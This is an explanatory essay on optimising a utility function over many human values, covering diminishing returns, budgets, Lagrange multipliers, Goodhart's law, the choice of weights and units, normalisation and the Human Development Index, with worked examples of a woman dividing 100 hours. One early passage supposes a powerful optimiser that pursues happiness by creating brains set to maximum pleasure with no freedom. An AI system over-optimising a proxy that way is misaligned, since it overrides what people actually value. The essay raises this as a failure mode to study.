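# Optimising a utility function over many human values: diminishing returns, budgets and trade-offs

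## Many values, one function, limited resources

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe how a shopper divides her income among goods. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, use them to describe an AI system's goals. People value many things, such as health, friendship, knowledge and freedom, but nobody has the time or money to maximise them all. Optimising a utility function over many human values means looking for the best achievable outcome, judged by all of these values together.

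One proposal from alignment theory combines many human values in a single utility function. Each value has diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less than the one before, and an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program) divides a fixed budget among the values. This is attractive because an agent that gains less and less from one value has a reason to turn to another before spending its whole budget, which is roughly how sensible people behave. But people may not want the resulting balance, particularly where more of one value directly damages another.

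### Why people seem to have many final values

If you ask someone why she saves money, she will name something the money can buy. If you keep asking why each answer is good, she will eventually say that it just is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses questions like these to explain intrinsic value: one thing may be good because of another, but the chain has to stop at something that is good for its own sake.

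In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena published one of the longest lists of final, or intrinsic, values. It includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, a just distribution of goods, adventure and a good reputation. Eliezer Yudkowsky later added it to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears, as *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. "Terminal value" is the usual name there for a final or intrinsic value.

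Hedonists hold that pleasure alone is good in itself and that friendship or knowledge matters only for the pleasure it brings. G. E. Moore objected in 1912 by comparing two worlds. One contains only pleasure, while the other contains slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. A hedonist has to call the first world better, which Moore found absurd.

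*Complexity of value*, an article on the alignment theory website Arbital, reaches a similar conclusion by considering a powerful optimiser. A little more freedom often makes people a little happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness, and had little power, might well promote freedom. With much more power, the same agent would look for a more direct route, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, with no freedom at all. Freedom looked like a means to happiness only because nobody had searched for a better one. A committed hedonist can still accept this outcome, so the argument will not persuade everyone, but it does show that values which rise together in daily life may stop doing so under strong optimisation.

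Hedonists are a minority. The philosopher Blum counts only a few contemporary defenders of value monism, the view that there is a single fundamental value, and adds that their opponents disagree about how many values there are and which they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Frankena's long list of values has no explicit entry for wild nature, which many people now value for itself, although Frankena might have replied that another heading covers it. Anyone who built a utility function directly from the list could easily leave out wild nature.

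### Why one function might still do

Someone can accept many final values and still put them all into one number, because utility in this sense records an order of preference. It is not a further good, like pleasure, that health and friendship produce. If she prefers a job with a short commute to one with a higher salary, the function assigns the first job a higher number, whatever her reasons.

This leaves the philosophical dispute about monism open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes the claim that many different things are valuable, which almost everyone accepts, from the more radical claim that no single value underlies them. People who accept the radical claim can still compare outcomes. The entry quotes Bernard Williams, who called it "utterly baseless" to assume that people need a common measure to weigh two considerations rationally. For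 example, people weigh a building's appearance against its cost without converting both into a third value.

A utility function requires a judgement about every pair of outcomes, even if the judgement is that they are equally good, and these judgements must be consistent. Someone who prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A has preferences that no utility function can represent. She is also easy to exploit, since she would pay a small fee for each swap and end up back in her original flat with less money.

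In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales examines one argument for using a single function, which is that highly capable AI systems would behave as if they maximised expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Even if this argument succeeds, it would settle only the form of the system's preferences, not their content. A machine that cared only about paperclips could be perfectly consistent.

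An agent that has to act will trade some of one value for some of another whether or not anyone has written down the terms. A single function also lets people inspect those terms and object to them. Writing the function is the hard part. Stuart Armstrong, the alignment researcher behind the proposal about diminishing returns, later drew up a research agenda on how to synthesise one person's preferences into a utility function. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* describes the agenda as leaving most of the work of inferring those preferences to the AI, while people supply the assumptions and the method.

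### What the agent can reach

Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week and cares about her fitness and her friendships. To put these into a utility function, she needs *value variables*, which are measurable features of the world that people care about. She might use the distance she can run without stopping and the number of evenings a month she spends with friends. Both measures simplify what she cares about. The second, for example, counts an evening spent looking at a phone as much as any other.

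Her ten hours are the *budget*, the fixed total of resources she can spend across all the value variables. The *feasible set* is all the combinations of value variables that the budget and the world allow. Changes in the world can alter this set even when the budget stays the same. If she injures a knee, she still has ten hours, but many combinations are no longer possible. If her friends take up running, new combinations become possible within the same ten hours.

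Some feasible combinations are wasteful. If she spends two of the ten hours on a television programme she does not enjoy, she could have had more fitness without seeing less of her friends. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of feasible outcomes in which she cannot raise one variable without lowering another. Armstrong (2019) points out in *When Goodharting is optimal* that the frontier's shape matters. On a rounded frontier, an outcome somewhere in the middle gives every aim a decent amount and a small mistake about what matters does little harm, but on a flat one the same mistake can send the agent to either end.

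All points on the frontier are efficient, and efficiency cannot choose among them. The utility function does that. In symbols, write x₁, …, xₙ for the value variables, b₁, …, bₙ for the amounts that the agent spends on each, and B for the budget. The agent may choose any amounts for which

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B,

and its choice, together with the way the world works, determines the x's. The feasible set F contains every combination that some permitted choice can bring about. The agent's task is to find the combination in F for which U(x₁, …, xₙ), the utility, is highest.

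Diminishing returns can arise in two places. Each extra unit of spending may produce less, as when the first hour of training each week adds more to the distance she can run than the tenth does. Or each extra unit of the product may be worth less, as with doughnuts, each of which gives less enjoyment than the last. The encyclopedia's entry on pluralism contrasts doughnuts with Johnny Cash songs, the tenth of which may please a listener as much as the first. So diminishing returns are common but not universal, though they seem hard to deny for values as broad as friendship and fun. Armstrong remarks that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one, although a function that simply added the two could give both universes the same score.

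### Proxies and Goodhart's law

An agent rarely maximises exactly what people want, because nobody can write that down in full. Instead it maximises a *proxy*, a function that stands in for the real aim. For example, a basketball coach uses height as a proxy for skill if he wants good players and picks the tallest ones.

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of intelligent agents, quotes him and uses the basketball draft to illustrate the mildest form of the law. Height correlates imperfectly with skill, so the tallest candidates will not be the best ones. A more worrying form appears when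 optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. The system's behaviour can then change sharply, with little or no warning.

According to the popular wording of Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law holds depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed, and that a long-tailed distribution, in which very large gaps are not vanishingly rare, favours the strong law.

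The woman with ten free hours can run into this on her own. If she tries to maximise the number of evenings she spends with friends, she may replace one long weekly dinner with three short visits. The number goes up, but the friendships may well suffer.

### The objection from the forest

Many proposed remedies for Goodhart's law involve abandoning expected utility maximisation. Armstrong (2018) argued in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that this was premature, and that ordinary expected utility maximisation can work if the utility function accounts for everything its designers know, including what they know about their own uncertainty. He illustrated this with a model in which an agent spreads a budget over 1,005 variables that people might care about, with diminishing returns on each.

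A commenter on the post raised three difficulties. The first was that variables in the real world are rarely independent. Someone may value both a clean environment and a civilisation that produces as much energy as possible, but producing the energy might involve strip-mining forests, so a gain in one variable would be a loss in the other. Armstrong replied that diminishing returns on the agent's budget capture this effect "to some extent", because an increase in one variable leaves less budget for the rest, and that more complicated trade-offs seem open to similar modelling. He conceded the other two difficulties, which concerned adversaries who divert resources to their own ends and human values that change over time.

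The reply conflates two kinds of competition between values. The first comes from the budget. Even without diminishing returns, values compete for a fixed total because a pound spent on energy cannot also be spent on the forest. The commenter meant a different kind. In Armstrong's model, each variable starts at zero, cannot fall below it, and depends only on what the agent spends on that variable. If the agent had never intended to spend anything on the forest, energy production would take nothing from it. In the commenter's example, energy production would still destroy trees, so the size of the forest depends on spending on both the forest and energy. The budget equation does not include this dependence, so it has to be added to the description of the feasible set.

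In a 2019 discussion under his later post, Armstrong wrote that scarce resources need not put aims in serious conflict, since most of the economy consists of exchanges that benefit both sides. He said the real problem is antagonistic aims, where a gain for one is a loss for the other.

The second claim is that this competition represents the trade-offs people would accept. Armstrong did not state this, but his answer depends on it, because the commenter was asking how to balance energy against a clean environment, and some balances are bad. A budget determines what the agent must give up, but not what people would be willing to give up. Two agents with the same budget and technology face the same competition between energy and forest, yet one may keep most of the trees while the other keeps hardly any, because their utility functions exchange forest for energy at different rates.

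*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 reply to Armstrong, discusses an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions is correct and gives each a weight. The weights set the rate at which the agent will trade one function off against another, but they don't guarantee any function a share of the resources. The same holds for the variables inside a single function, so giving the forest a weight of one tenth does not reserve a tenth of the budget for it or protect a tenth of the trees.

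People may also have no settled trade-off rate for the function to copy. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a LessWrong post, objects that the usual framing of Goodhart's law assumes each person has a definite set of true values to compare with the proxy. It argues that any attempt to infer values from human beings involves theoretical choices, such as what to do when someone says different things at different times. If a person would protect the forest on Monday but approve the mine on Friday, after a cold week and a high heating bill, the designer has no single rate to write down.

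Both claims therefore need testing. Testing the first means comparing the model's feasible set with what happens in the world when an agent raises one variable. Testing the second means comparing the trade-offs the agent makes with those people would agree to.

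## How diminishing returns and a budget divide resources

Before anyone can compare an agent's trade-offs with those people would accept, they need to know which trade-offs the agent will make. For simple utility functions this takes only a short calculation. Over ten weeks, the woman with ten free hours a week has 100 hours. Suppose she cares about health, friendship and knowledge, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and that an hour buys one unit of any of them. (How anyone would arrive at such weights is a separate problem.) Her utility function is then

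U = 3v(h) + 2v(f) + v(k),

where h, f and k are the amounts of health, friendship and knowledge, and v is a curve that turns an amount into value. This is an *additive function*, a sum of terms that each depend on one variable only.

If v is a straight line, so that v(x) = x, each hour adds 3 if she spends it on health, 2 on friendship and 1 on knowledge, however much of each she already has. She therefore does best by spending all 100 hours on health. Economists call this a *corner solution*, an optimum in which at least one variable is zero. Friendship gets no time even though it has two thirds of the weight of health, and it would still get none if its weight rose to 2.99. Armstrong describes a robot in the same position, which can stand on one of two squares, only one of which earns a reward each turn. The robot gives the left square a 50.1% chance of being the right one, so its best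 policy is to go left and stay there forever.

### The rule of equal marginal value

Now let v be the square root. This function is *strictly concave*, meaning its curve bends downward everywhere, so all three variables have diminishing returns. Suppose she starts by giving 33⅓ hours to each variable. More time on health then raises utility at a rate of 0.26 per hour, compared with 0.17 for friendship and 0.09 for knowledge, so she gains by moving time from knowledge to health. This lowers the rate for health and raises the rate for knowledge. The split is best when all three rates are equal, because no further move then raises utility.

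The method of Lagrange multipliers finds this split directly. Write xᵢ for the amount of variable i, wᵢ for its weight, cᵢ for the cost of one unit and B for the budget. The agent wants to maximise

w₁v(x₁) + … + wₙv(xₙ), subject to c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = B.

The method subtracts a charge, λ, for every unit of budget that the agent uses:

L = w₁v(x₁) + … + wₙv(xₙ) − λ(c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ − B).

Once λ is in place, the variables no longer compete directly. The agent can choose each one separately, as if it were paying λ in utility for every hour. It buys more of variable i until the last bit is worth exactly what it costs. Writing v′ for the slope of v, this means

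wᵢv′(xᵢ) = λcᵢ, or wᵢv′(xᵢ) / cᵢ = λ.

The left side of the second equation is the *marginal value per unit of budget*, which is how much utility rises when slightly more of the budget goes to variable i. Since λ is the same for all variables, every funded variable ends with the same marginal value per unit of budget. Economists call this Gossen's second law, after Hermann Heinrich Gossen, who set it out in 1854. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls the marginal value per unit of budget *sensitivity*. It defines sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in a variable, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up, so the definition also covers variables for which each additional unit uses up more of the constraint than the last.

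λ also has a meaning of its own. Let the budget grow slightly, and write U* for the best utility the agent can get from it. The extra utility is the sum of wᵢv′(xᵢ) times the extra amount of each variable. By the rule above, this equals λ times the sum of cᵢ times those extra amounts. But that last sum is just the cost of the extra purchases, which has to equal the extra budget. So dU*/dB = λ, and the multiplier is the value of one more unit of budget. *Optimization with an equality constraint*, a chapter of the economist Martin Osborne's course in mathematical methods, derives this result and applies it to a firm that has to use equal amounts of two inputs by law, although it would earn more with extra units of the second. If an inspector offers to overlook a small excess, the largest bribe worth paying is λ times the excess. With the prices and production function that Osborne chooses,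 λ is one third.

In the woman's case, the rule for square roots reads

3 / (2√h) = 2 / (2√f) = 1 / (2√k) = λ.

The square roots of the three amounts must therefore be in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, and the amounts themselves 9 : 4 : 1. The best split of 100 hours is about 64 for health, 29 for friendship and 7 for knowledge, and λ is 0.187. As a check, a budget of 101 hours would raise her highest possible utility from 37.417 to 37.603, a gain of almost exactly λ.

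She does not have to use all her time. Osborne's *Optimization with inequality constraints* covers this case with a condition called complementary slackness, which says that either the agent uses the whole budget, or λ is zero and more budget would be worth nothing. The condition becomes useful when there are several budgets. Suppose an hour with friends also costs £10. If she has £400, her roughly 29 hours of friendship cost £286, so money does not limit her and its multiplier is zero. If she has only £200, she has to stop at 20 hours of friendship, and she spends 72 of the other 80 hours on health and 8 on knowledge. The next hour with friends would now be worth 0.22, while the next hour of health or knowledge would be worth 0.18. The rule of equal marginal value per hour fails here because friendship also uses money, which is now scarce.

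The rule also depends on diminishing returns. If v(x) were x², each further unit would add more than the one before. The marginal values would be equal at about 18 hours of health, 27 of friendship and 55 of knowledge, for a utility of roughly 5,450, whereas putting all 100 hours into health would give 30,000. Of all the ways to use up her time, the split with equal marginal values gives the lowest utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the utility function is concave and each further unit uses at least as much of the budget as the one before, no feasible outcome is better than one where the agent has used its whole budget and all sensitivities are equal.

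### The exchange rate

A utility function's *exchange rate* between two variables is how much of one can be traded for a little more of the other without changing the total utility. Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution. For an additive function, the exchange rate between health and knowledge is the marginal value of health divided by the marginal value of knowledge. With straight lines it is always 3, so a unit of health is worth three units of knowledge however much knowledge she has. With square roots it is 3√(k/h), which is 3 when she has equal amounts of both, falls as health grows and knowledge shrinks, and reaches 1 at her best split.

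The exchange rate at her optimum has to be 1 because a unit of health and a unit of knowledge take the same time. If she still valued a unit of health at two units of knowledge, she could gain by moving time from knowledge to health. At any optimum where both variables draw on a single budget and each receives some of it, the exchange rate equals the ratio of the budget each uses per unit, whatever the weights. Someone with weights of 1, 2 and 3 would choose different amounts, 7 hours of health and 64 of knowledge, but would also end at an exchange rate of 1. The two people's exchange rates differ only when compared at the same combination of amounts.

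### From straight lines to the lowest variable

Returns diminish faster with logarithms than with square roots. The slope of ln x is 1/x, so the rule becomes 3/h = 2/f = 1/k, and the hours are proportional to the weights. She spends 50 hours on health, 33 on friendship and 17 on knowledge.

Straight lines, square roots and logarithms all belong to one family of curves. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take it from the economics of risk and use it to reshape the rewards that train a language model. The formula is

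v(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), with v(x) = ln x when γ = 1.

The number γ sets how quickly returns diminish. The slope of the curve is x^(−γ), so when costs are equal, the rule of equal marginal value makes each amount proportional to wᵢ^(1/γ). The curve is a straight line at γ = 0 and a square root at γ = ½, apart from constants that don't affect the allocation. Subtracting 1 in the formula doesn't affect the allocation either, but it makes the curve approach the logarithm as γ approaches 1.

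| Curve | γ | Health | Friendship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Square root | ½ | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| Logarithm | 1 | 50 | 33 | 17 |
| Negative reciprocal | 2 | 42 | 34 | 24 |
| Very sharp curve | 10 | 35 | 34 | 31 |
| Lowest variable only | no limit | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Economists usually write the combined function as (w₁x₁^(1−γ) + … + wₙxₙ^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)) and call functions of this form the constant-elasticity-of-substitution family. The outer power changes the function's values but not their order, so the best split stays the same. The elasticity of substitution is 1/γ. If a unit of one variable comes to use 1% more of the budget relative to a unit of another, the ratio of the first to the second that the agent chooses falls by about 1/γ per cent. Economists call this elasticity constant because it is the same at every combination of amounts. The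 proportions also don't depend on the size of the budget. With square roots, the woman would divide 1,000 hours in the same ratio as 100.

The last row of the table is the limit as γ grows. There the function equals the amount of the lowest variable, and the weights no longer matter. An extra hour on health alone adds nothing, because the other two variables stay at the minimum. An extra hour spread evenly over all three raises the minimum by a third of a unit. This function also puts the most time into whichever variable takes the most hours per unit. If a unit of knowledge took two hours instead of one, she would spend 50 hours on knowledge and 25 on each of the others, and end with 25 units of each. With logarithms, the same change would not affect how she divides her time.

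A *soft minimum* is a smooth function that depends mostly, but not only, on the lowest variable. A member of the family with a large γ, just short of the limit, is one example. Suppose she had 45 units of health, 45 of friendship and only 10 of knowledge. With γ = 2, she would trade health for a small increase in knowledge at a rate of about 7 units to one. With γ = 10, the rate would be over a million to one. Armstrong's *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* suggests a soft minimum as an alternative to the strict one because it allows less conservative trade-offs. Under a strict minimum, no improvement in the other variables can make up for even a tiny loss in the lowest.

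### Which curves leave nothing out

Diminishing returns stop an agent from abandoning a value altogether only if the value's curve is steep enough at zero. According to *Optimization with inequality constraints*, a variable that cannot go below zero may get nothing at the optimum only if its first bit of spending would add no more than λ per unit of budget. In the straight-line case, λ is 3, the value of another hour of health. The first hour of friendship would add 2 and the first hour of knowledge 1, so both stay at zero.

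The Inada conditions, named after the economist Ken-Ichi Inada, describe a curve for which this cannot happen. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain them with bread:

1. More bread always gives more utility.
2. Each new piece adds less than the last.
3. As the amount of bread grows without limit, the value of another piece falls towards zero.
4. As the amount shrinks to nothing, the value of another piece rises without limit.

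The fourth condition ensures that every variable gets a share of the budget. If the marginal utility of knowledge rises above any finite λ as knowledge approaches zero, an agent that has spent no time on knowledge can always gain by moving a little time to it. Every curve in the family with γ above zero meets all four conditions, so none of them leads to a corner solution as long as each unit of a variable takes a fixed amount of the budget.

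Many concave curves lack the fourth property. One example is v(x) = ln(50 + x), which treats the woman as if she already had 50 units of each variable before she spent any time. This curve bends downward everywhere, but its slope at zero is only 1/50. With this curve, she spends 70 hours on health, 30 on friendship and none on knowledge. Another hour of either health or friendship would add 0.025, while the first hour of knowledge would add only 0.02. Spending no time on knowledge may be sensible, since she would still have the 50 units she started with.

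Engineers meet the same pattern when they divide a fixed amount of power among communication channels. Gowers, Hill and colleagues, in *Water Filling in Communications*, write the rate of channel i as log(αᵢ + xᵢ), where xᵢ is its power and a larger αᵢ marks a worse channel. The method is called water-filling because the power is pictured as water poured into connected vessels with floors at heights αᵢ, where it covers the lowest floors first. An exercise in TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling* has four channels, with αᵢ of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5, and a total power of 4. The best division gives them 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The fourth channel gets no power until the total passes 7.

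The third Inada condition explains why the fourth channel eventually gets some power. As the budget grows, the marginal value of every variable already receiving resources falls towards zero, so λ eventually drops below the value of the first unit of any neglected variable. When the woman starts with 50 units of each, she begins to spend time on knowledge once she has more than 150 hours. Armstrong finds something similar when he changes his robot's rewards so that, after n turns on a square, the next turn there gives 1/(log n + 1) instead of 1. These returns diminish so slowly that he calls them almost linear. Yet the robot's best policy is now to return to each square infinitely often, provided it gives some weight to both squares and discounts later rewards.

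A guaranteed share may still be tiny. With γ = 0.1, the Inada conditions hold, but the woman would spend just over 98 hours on health, under two on friendship and six seconds on knowledge. A share can also be tiny because a variable needs a lot of investment. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, some variables are "stiff", meaning they need 40 times as much investment as the others to reach the same level. Under square-root returns, an agent that maximises the average gives a stiff variable one fortieth of the investment it gives an equally weighted ordinary one, and the stiff variable reaches one fortieth of the level. This is why the stiff variables are barely above zero in Armstrong's graph, although the slope at zero is infinite for each of them.

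Extra amounts of other variables can sometimes make up for losing one entirely, even if its curve has an infinite slope at zero. If the woman with square roots could no longer study at all, 7.7 extra hours for health and friendship would make up for it. With logarithms no number of hours could, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This difference matters when a variable takes time to get started. Suppose that she must spend eight hours enrolling and travelling before she can learn anything. Under square roots she would do better to drop knowledge and spend all her time on the other two, even though the curve satisfies all four conditions. Those conditions guarantee that she will spend some time on knowledge only if a little time yields a little knowledge.

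### Curvature in value and curvature in production

So far an hour has always bought one unit, and the diminishing returns have come from v. Suppose instead that they come from production: v is a straight line, but reaching x units takes x² hours. One unit of health then costs an hour, and eight units cost 64. Her task is to maximise 3h + 2f + k subject to

h² + f² + k² = 100.

The rule of equal marginal value makes h, f and k proportional to 3, 2 and 1. She ends with about 8 units of health, 5.3 of friendship and 2.7 of knowledge, which take 64, 29 and 7 hours, the same as before. The two cases give the same hours for any budget and any weights, because spending b hours on health adds 3√b to utility in both. We therefore can't tell from her timetable alone whether she values each extra unit of health less or finds it harder to produce.

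Some definitions combine the two. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* measures the utility of resources by the best outcome an agent could attain with them, and calls an agent concave if it values further resources less the more it has. Both versions of the woman are concave in this sense, since the highest utility either can reach with a budget B is √(14B). In Armstrong's 2018 post, an investment of 200 sets a variable to about 14, as a square root would, and the utility function is a plain average of the variables. Taken literally, all the curvature in that model is in production, as in an example by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with linear utility and a quadratic constraint. In the 2019 post, Armstrong argued instead that people fear extreme outcomes because their preferences themselves are not linear.

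The two versions lead to different allocations when technology improves. Suppose the woman finds a method that makes every hour as productive as the first, so that each hour produces one unit. If her diminishing returns were all in production, they are now gone, and with linear value she moves to the corner solution of 100 units of health, no friendship and no knowledge. By her own utility function this is a great success, since utility rises from 37 to 300. Her values haven't changed; she had been seeing her friends only because each extra hour spent on health produced less than the one before.

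A partial breakthrough can divert most resources to the value with the lowest weight. Suppose the new method works only for knowledge, which has the lowest weight, so that another hour of study now always adds 1. She spends time on health only until the marginal value of another hour falls to 1, which takes 2¼ hours, and on friendship until it reaches the same point, which takes one hour. The remaining 96¾ hours go to knowledge. Health still has the highest weight, but that doesn't secure it a large share of her time once another variable no longer has diminishing returns. This should worry anyone who relies on production costs to keep a capable AI system balanced, because people would often want such a system to find cheaper ways to produce things.

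Diminishing returns in value remain after the same change. If v and production both follow a square root, she spends 55 hours on health, 32 on friends and 13 on study. After a breakthrough makes output proportional to hours in all three, she spends 64, 29 and 7. She gives more time to health but still sees her friends and studies.

How much a productivity gain changes the split depends on γ. Suppose production is linear and an hour spent on health now produces ten units instead of one. With square-root value (γ = 1/2), she moves time to health, and the split between health, friendship and knowledge becomes 95, 4 and 1 hours. With logarithmic value (γ = 1), it remains 50, 33 and 17, because a tenfold gain in productivity adds the same constant to utility however she divides her time. With γ = 2, she cuts health to 18 hours and gives the time she saves to friendship and knowledge, but still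 ends up much healthier than before. Curvature in the value function is therefore enough to prevent a corner solution here, but if γ is below 1, the value that becomes easier to produce can still take up most of her time.

Someone's choices under one technology are not enough to show whether her diminishing returns lie in production or in value. Production is easier to measure, since a fitness test can show how much each extra hour of training achieves. To measure value, an observer has to ask about outcomes without bringing in the hours. Armstrong proposes a test of this kind, which takes two small changes to the world that together leave it as good as before and makes both a million times larger. If the result is typically much worse, as he expects, then value is not linear. On a smaller scale, if the woman's value were linear, she would be just as happy with no friendship and 44% more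 health. If she would turn that down, her timetable alone is not a safe guide to what she wants.

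## Choosing units, weights and curves

The rule of equal marginal value determines how to divide a budget once the units, weights and curves are set, but not how to choose them. In the example of the woman with 100 hours, the weights of 3, 2 and 1 were assumptions, and so was the size of a unit of health, friendship or knowledge. Changing any of these can shift most of her time from one value to another, even when the change looks purely technical.

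### Diminishing in which unit?

Suppose a man gains the same value from every tenfold rise in his income. Going from £1,000 a year to £10,000 is worth as much to him as going from £10,000 to £100,000, so his returns diminish fast when income is measured in pounds. If he counts digits instead, each extra digit adds the same value, so his returns are constant. If he records the square root of the number of digits, his returns increase, even though his preferences are the same in all three cases.

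Whether a curve is concave therefore depends on the unit, and so does the distinction between diminishing returns in value and in production. Suppose a woman gains one unit of health per hour and values health by its square root. If she records the square root of her health instead, she values every new unit equally but needs x² hours to produce x of them. To say where the diminishing returns lie, we have to fix the unit independently, for instance as the kilometres she can run. This is harder for friendship, because there is no obvious sense in which one friendship is twice as deep as another, so we cannot say whether depth has diminishing returns until we choose a scale for it.

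### Changing the unit changes the weight

Changing only the size of a unit, such as from metres to centimetres, can't turn a straight line into a curve, but it can change the effective weights. Suppose the woman starts recording knowledge in units one hundredth as large, so that an hour of study counts as 100 units, and leaves the rest of her utility function alone. With straight lines, the time she spends on knowledge rises from none to all of her hours. With square roots it rises from 7 hours to 88, with logarithms it stays at 17 hours, and with the negative reciprocal (γ = 2) it falls from 24 hours to 3.

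In general, if s new units make up one old unit, a variable's weight w effectively becomes w × s^(1−γ). A smaller unit raises the effective weight when γ is below 1. It lowers the effective weight when γ is above 1, because the larger numbers put the variable on a much flatter part of its curve. The same formula applies to a hundredfold gain in productivity, but here she learns no more per hour than before.

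Changing the units inside a logarithm doesn't change the best allocation, because ln(100x) is ln x plus a constant. But moving the scale's zero can change it. The function ln(50 + x), which left knowledge with no time, is an ordinary logarithm with its zero moved by 50 units.

So a weight means little without its unit. Nobody can check the claim that health matters three times as much as knowledge until the speaker says how much of each is being compared. If a designer asks people to rate their values from one to ten without specifying amounts, the ratings can't yet be used as weights in the formula.

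### Normalisation and its distortions

Normalisation puts variables on a common scale before anyone weights them. One common method uses the formula

normalised value = (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest),

so that every variable runs from 0 to 1. Metres and centimetres then give the same score.

Armstrong recommends normalisation for an agent weighing several candidate reward functions, some of which are much easier to raise than others. An agent that maximises their weighted average will put its effort into the easy ones. This is worrying because flourishing lives may be hard to bring about, while a recorded variable called "flourishing" may be easy to raise. If the designer rescales every function so that its best achievable score is 1, the easy ones lose this advantage. Armstrong grants that all the standard normalisation methods introduce small distortions.

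The distortions can be large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the woman gives salary and free evenings equal weight and normalises both over the jobs on offer. Job A pays £40,000 and leaves 12 free evenings a month, job B pays £50,000 and leaves 8, and job C pays £30,000 and leaves 6. A scores 0.5 for salary and 1 for evenings, B scores 1 and 0.33, and she takes A. If C instead paid £38,000 and left no free evenings, A would score 0.17 and 1, B would score 1 and 0.67, and she would take B. Changing C reverses her choice between A and B, even though C is the worst job on both counts in either case.

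Fixed limits avoid this, but someone has to choose them, and choosing a wider range for a variable has the same effect as lowering its weight. Normalising by what is achievable also hides differences in how much is at stake. If the most a person could gain is one extra evening with friends on one variable and ten extra years of life on another, both gains score 1.

It may not be possible to normalise a whole utility function. The textbook chapter *Utility* explains that if utility has an upper and a lower bound, labelling them 1 and 0 is a harmless convention. But there might be an endless series of outcomes, each better than the last by the same amount, and then utility would have no upper bound. Philosophers disagree about whether such a series is possible.

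### What wrong weights cost

Nobody will get the weights exactly right, but diminishing returns can limit the harm from a mistake. Suppose the woman's true weights for health, friendship and knowledge are 3, 2 and 1, but an agent that plans her time uses 2, 3 and 1. With square-root curves, the agent gives health 29 hours, friendship 64 and knowledge 7. By her true weights, this split is worth 34.7, about 7% less than the 37.4 she would get from the best split. With straight lines, the agent puts all 100 hours into friendship, which is worth 200 by her true weights, a third less than the 300 she would get by putting them all into health.

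Percentage losses of utility cannot always be compared between curves, because the point where a logarithm equals zero depends on the unit. A fairer comparison converts each loss into hours by finding the smaller budget that would have given her the same utility if the agent had divided it correctly. The table does this for the swapped weights and the mistake with the unit of knowledge.

| Curve | Hours lost by swapping the first two weights | Hours lost by recording knowledge in units 100 times too small |
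|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33 | 67 |
| Square root | 14 | 67 |
| Logarithm | 7 | 0 |
| Negative reciprocal | 3 | 60 |

With concave curves, moderate errors reduce utility only slightly. At the best split, an extra hour adds the same utility wherever she spends it, so moving a little time from one value to another changes almost nothing, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. With square roots, setting the weight for health 10% too high lowers her utility by 0.1%, and setting it 20% too high lowers it by nearly 0.4%. With straight lines, neither error lowers her utility, because health already gets all her time. An error lowers it only if it changes which value has the highest weight, because all her time then goes to the wrong value.

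This tolerance doesn't extend to errors of a factor of a hundred, which are easy to make by getting a unit wrong. With errors that large, the square root does no better than the straight line.

### Getting the curve wrong

A reader of Armstrong's work objected that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could bring back a slightly milder form of the problems of ignoring diminishing returns.

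The loss from using the wrong curve depends on how far it is from the true one. If her true curve is a logarithm and the agent uses a square root, she loses the equivalent of 6 hours, about as much as she would if two weights were swapped. If the agent uses the nearly straight curve with γ = 0.1, it puts almost all her time into health, and her 100 hours are worth only as much to her as 11 hours divided well.

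Averaging over the possible curves doesn't solve this. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that all three values follow straight lines or that all three follow logarithms, and maximises the average of the two utility functions. It then spends 97½ hours on health, two on friendship and half an hour on knowledge. The logarithms flatten out after a few hours while the straight lines keep rising at the same rate, so the straight lines determine where nearly all the time goes. The split also depends on how the straight lines are scaled against the logarithms, which is the problem of normalisation again.

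### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has to make all these choices for its Human Development Index (HDI), which summarises health, education and income in one number for each country. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) set out the method. UNDP normalises life expectancy between 20 and 85 years, and for education it averages two normalised measures of schooling. It normalises income per person, adjusted for local prices, between $100 and $75,000 a year, but takes logarithms first, on the grounds that each additional dollar does less to expand what people can do.

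These limits are still a good guide to the index in UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026). Applying them to the figures in Outlook India's *India Crosses High Human Development Threshold* (2026) gives India a score within 0.001 of the published 0.700. The same calculation for Bangladesh, using figures from Bangladesh Chronicle's *Bangladesh slips one place to 134th on UN Human Development Index* (2026), is also within 0.001 of the published 0.681.

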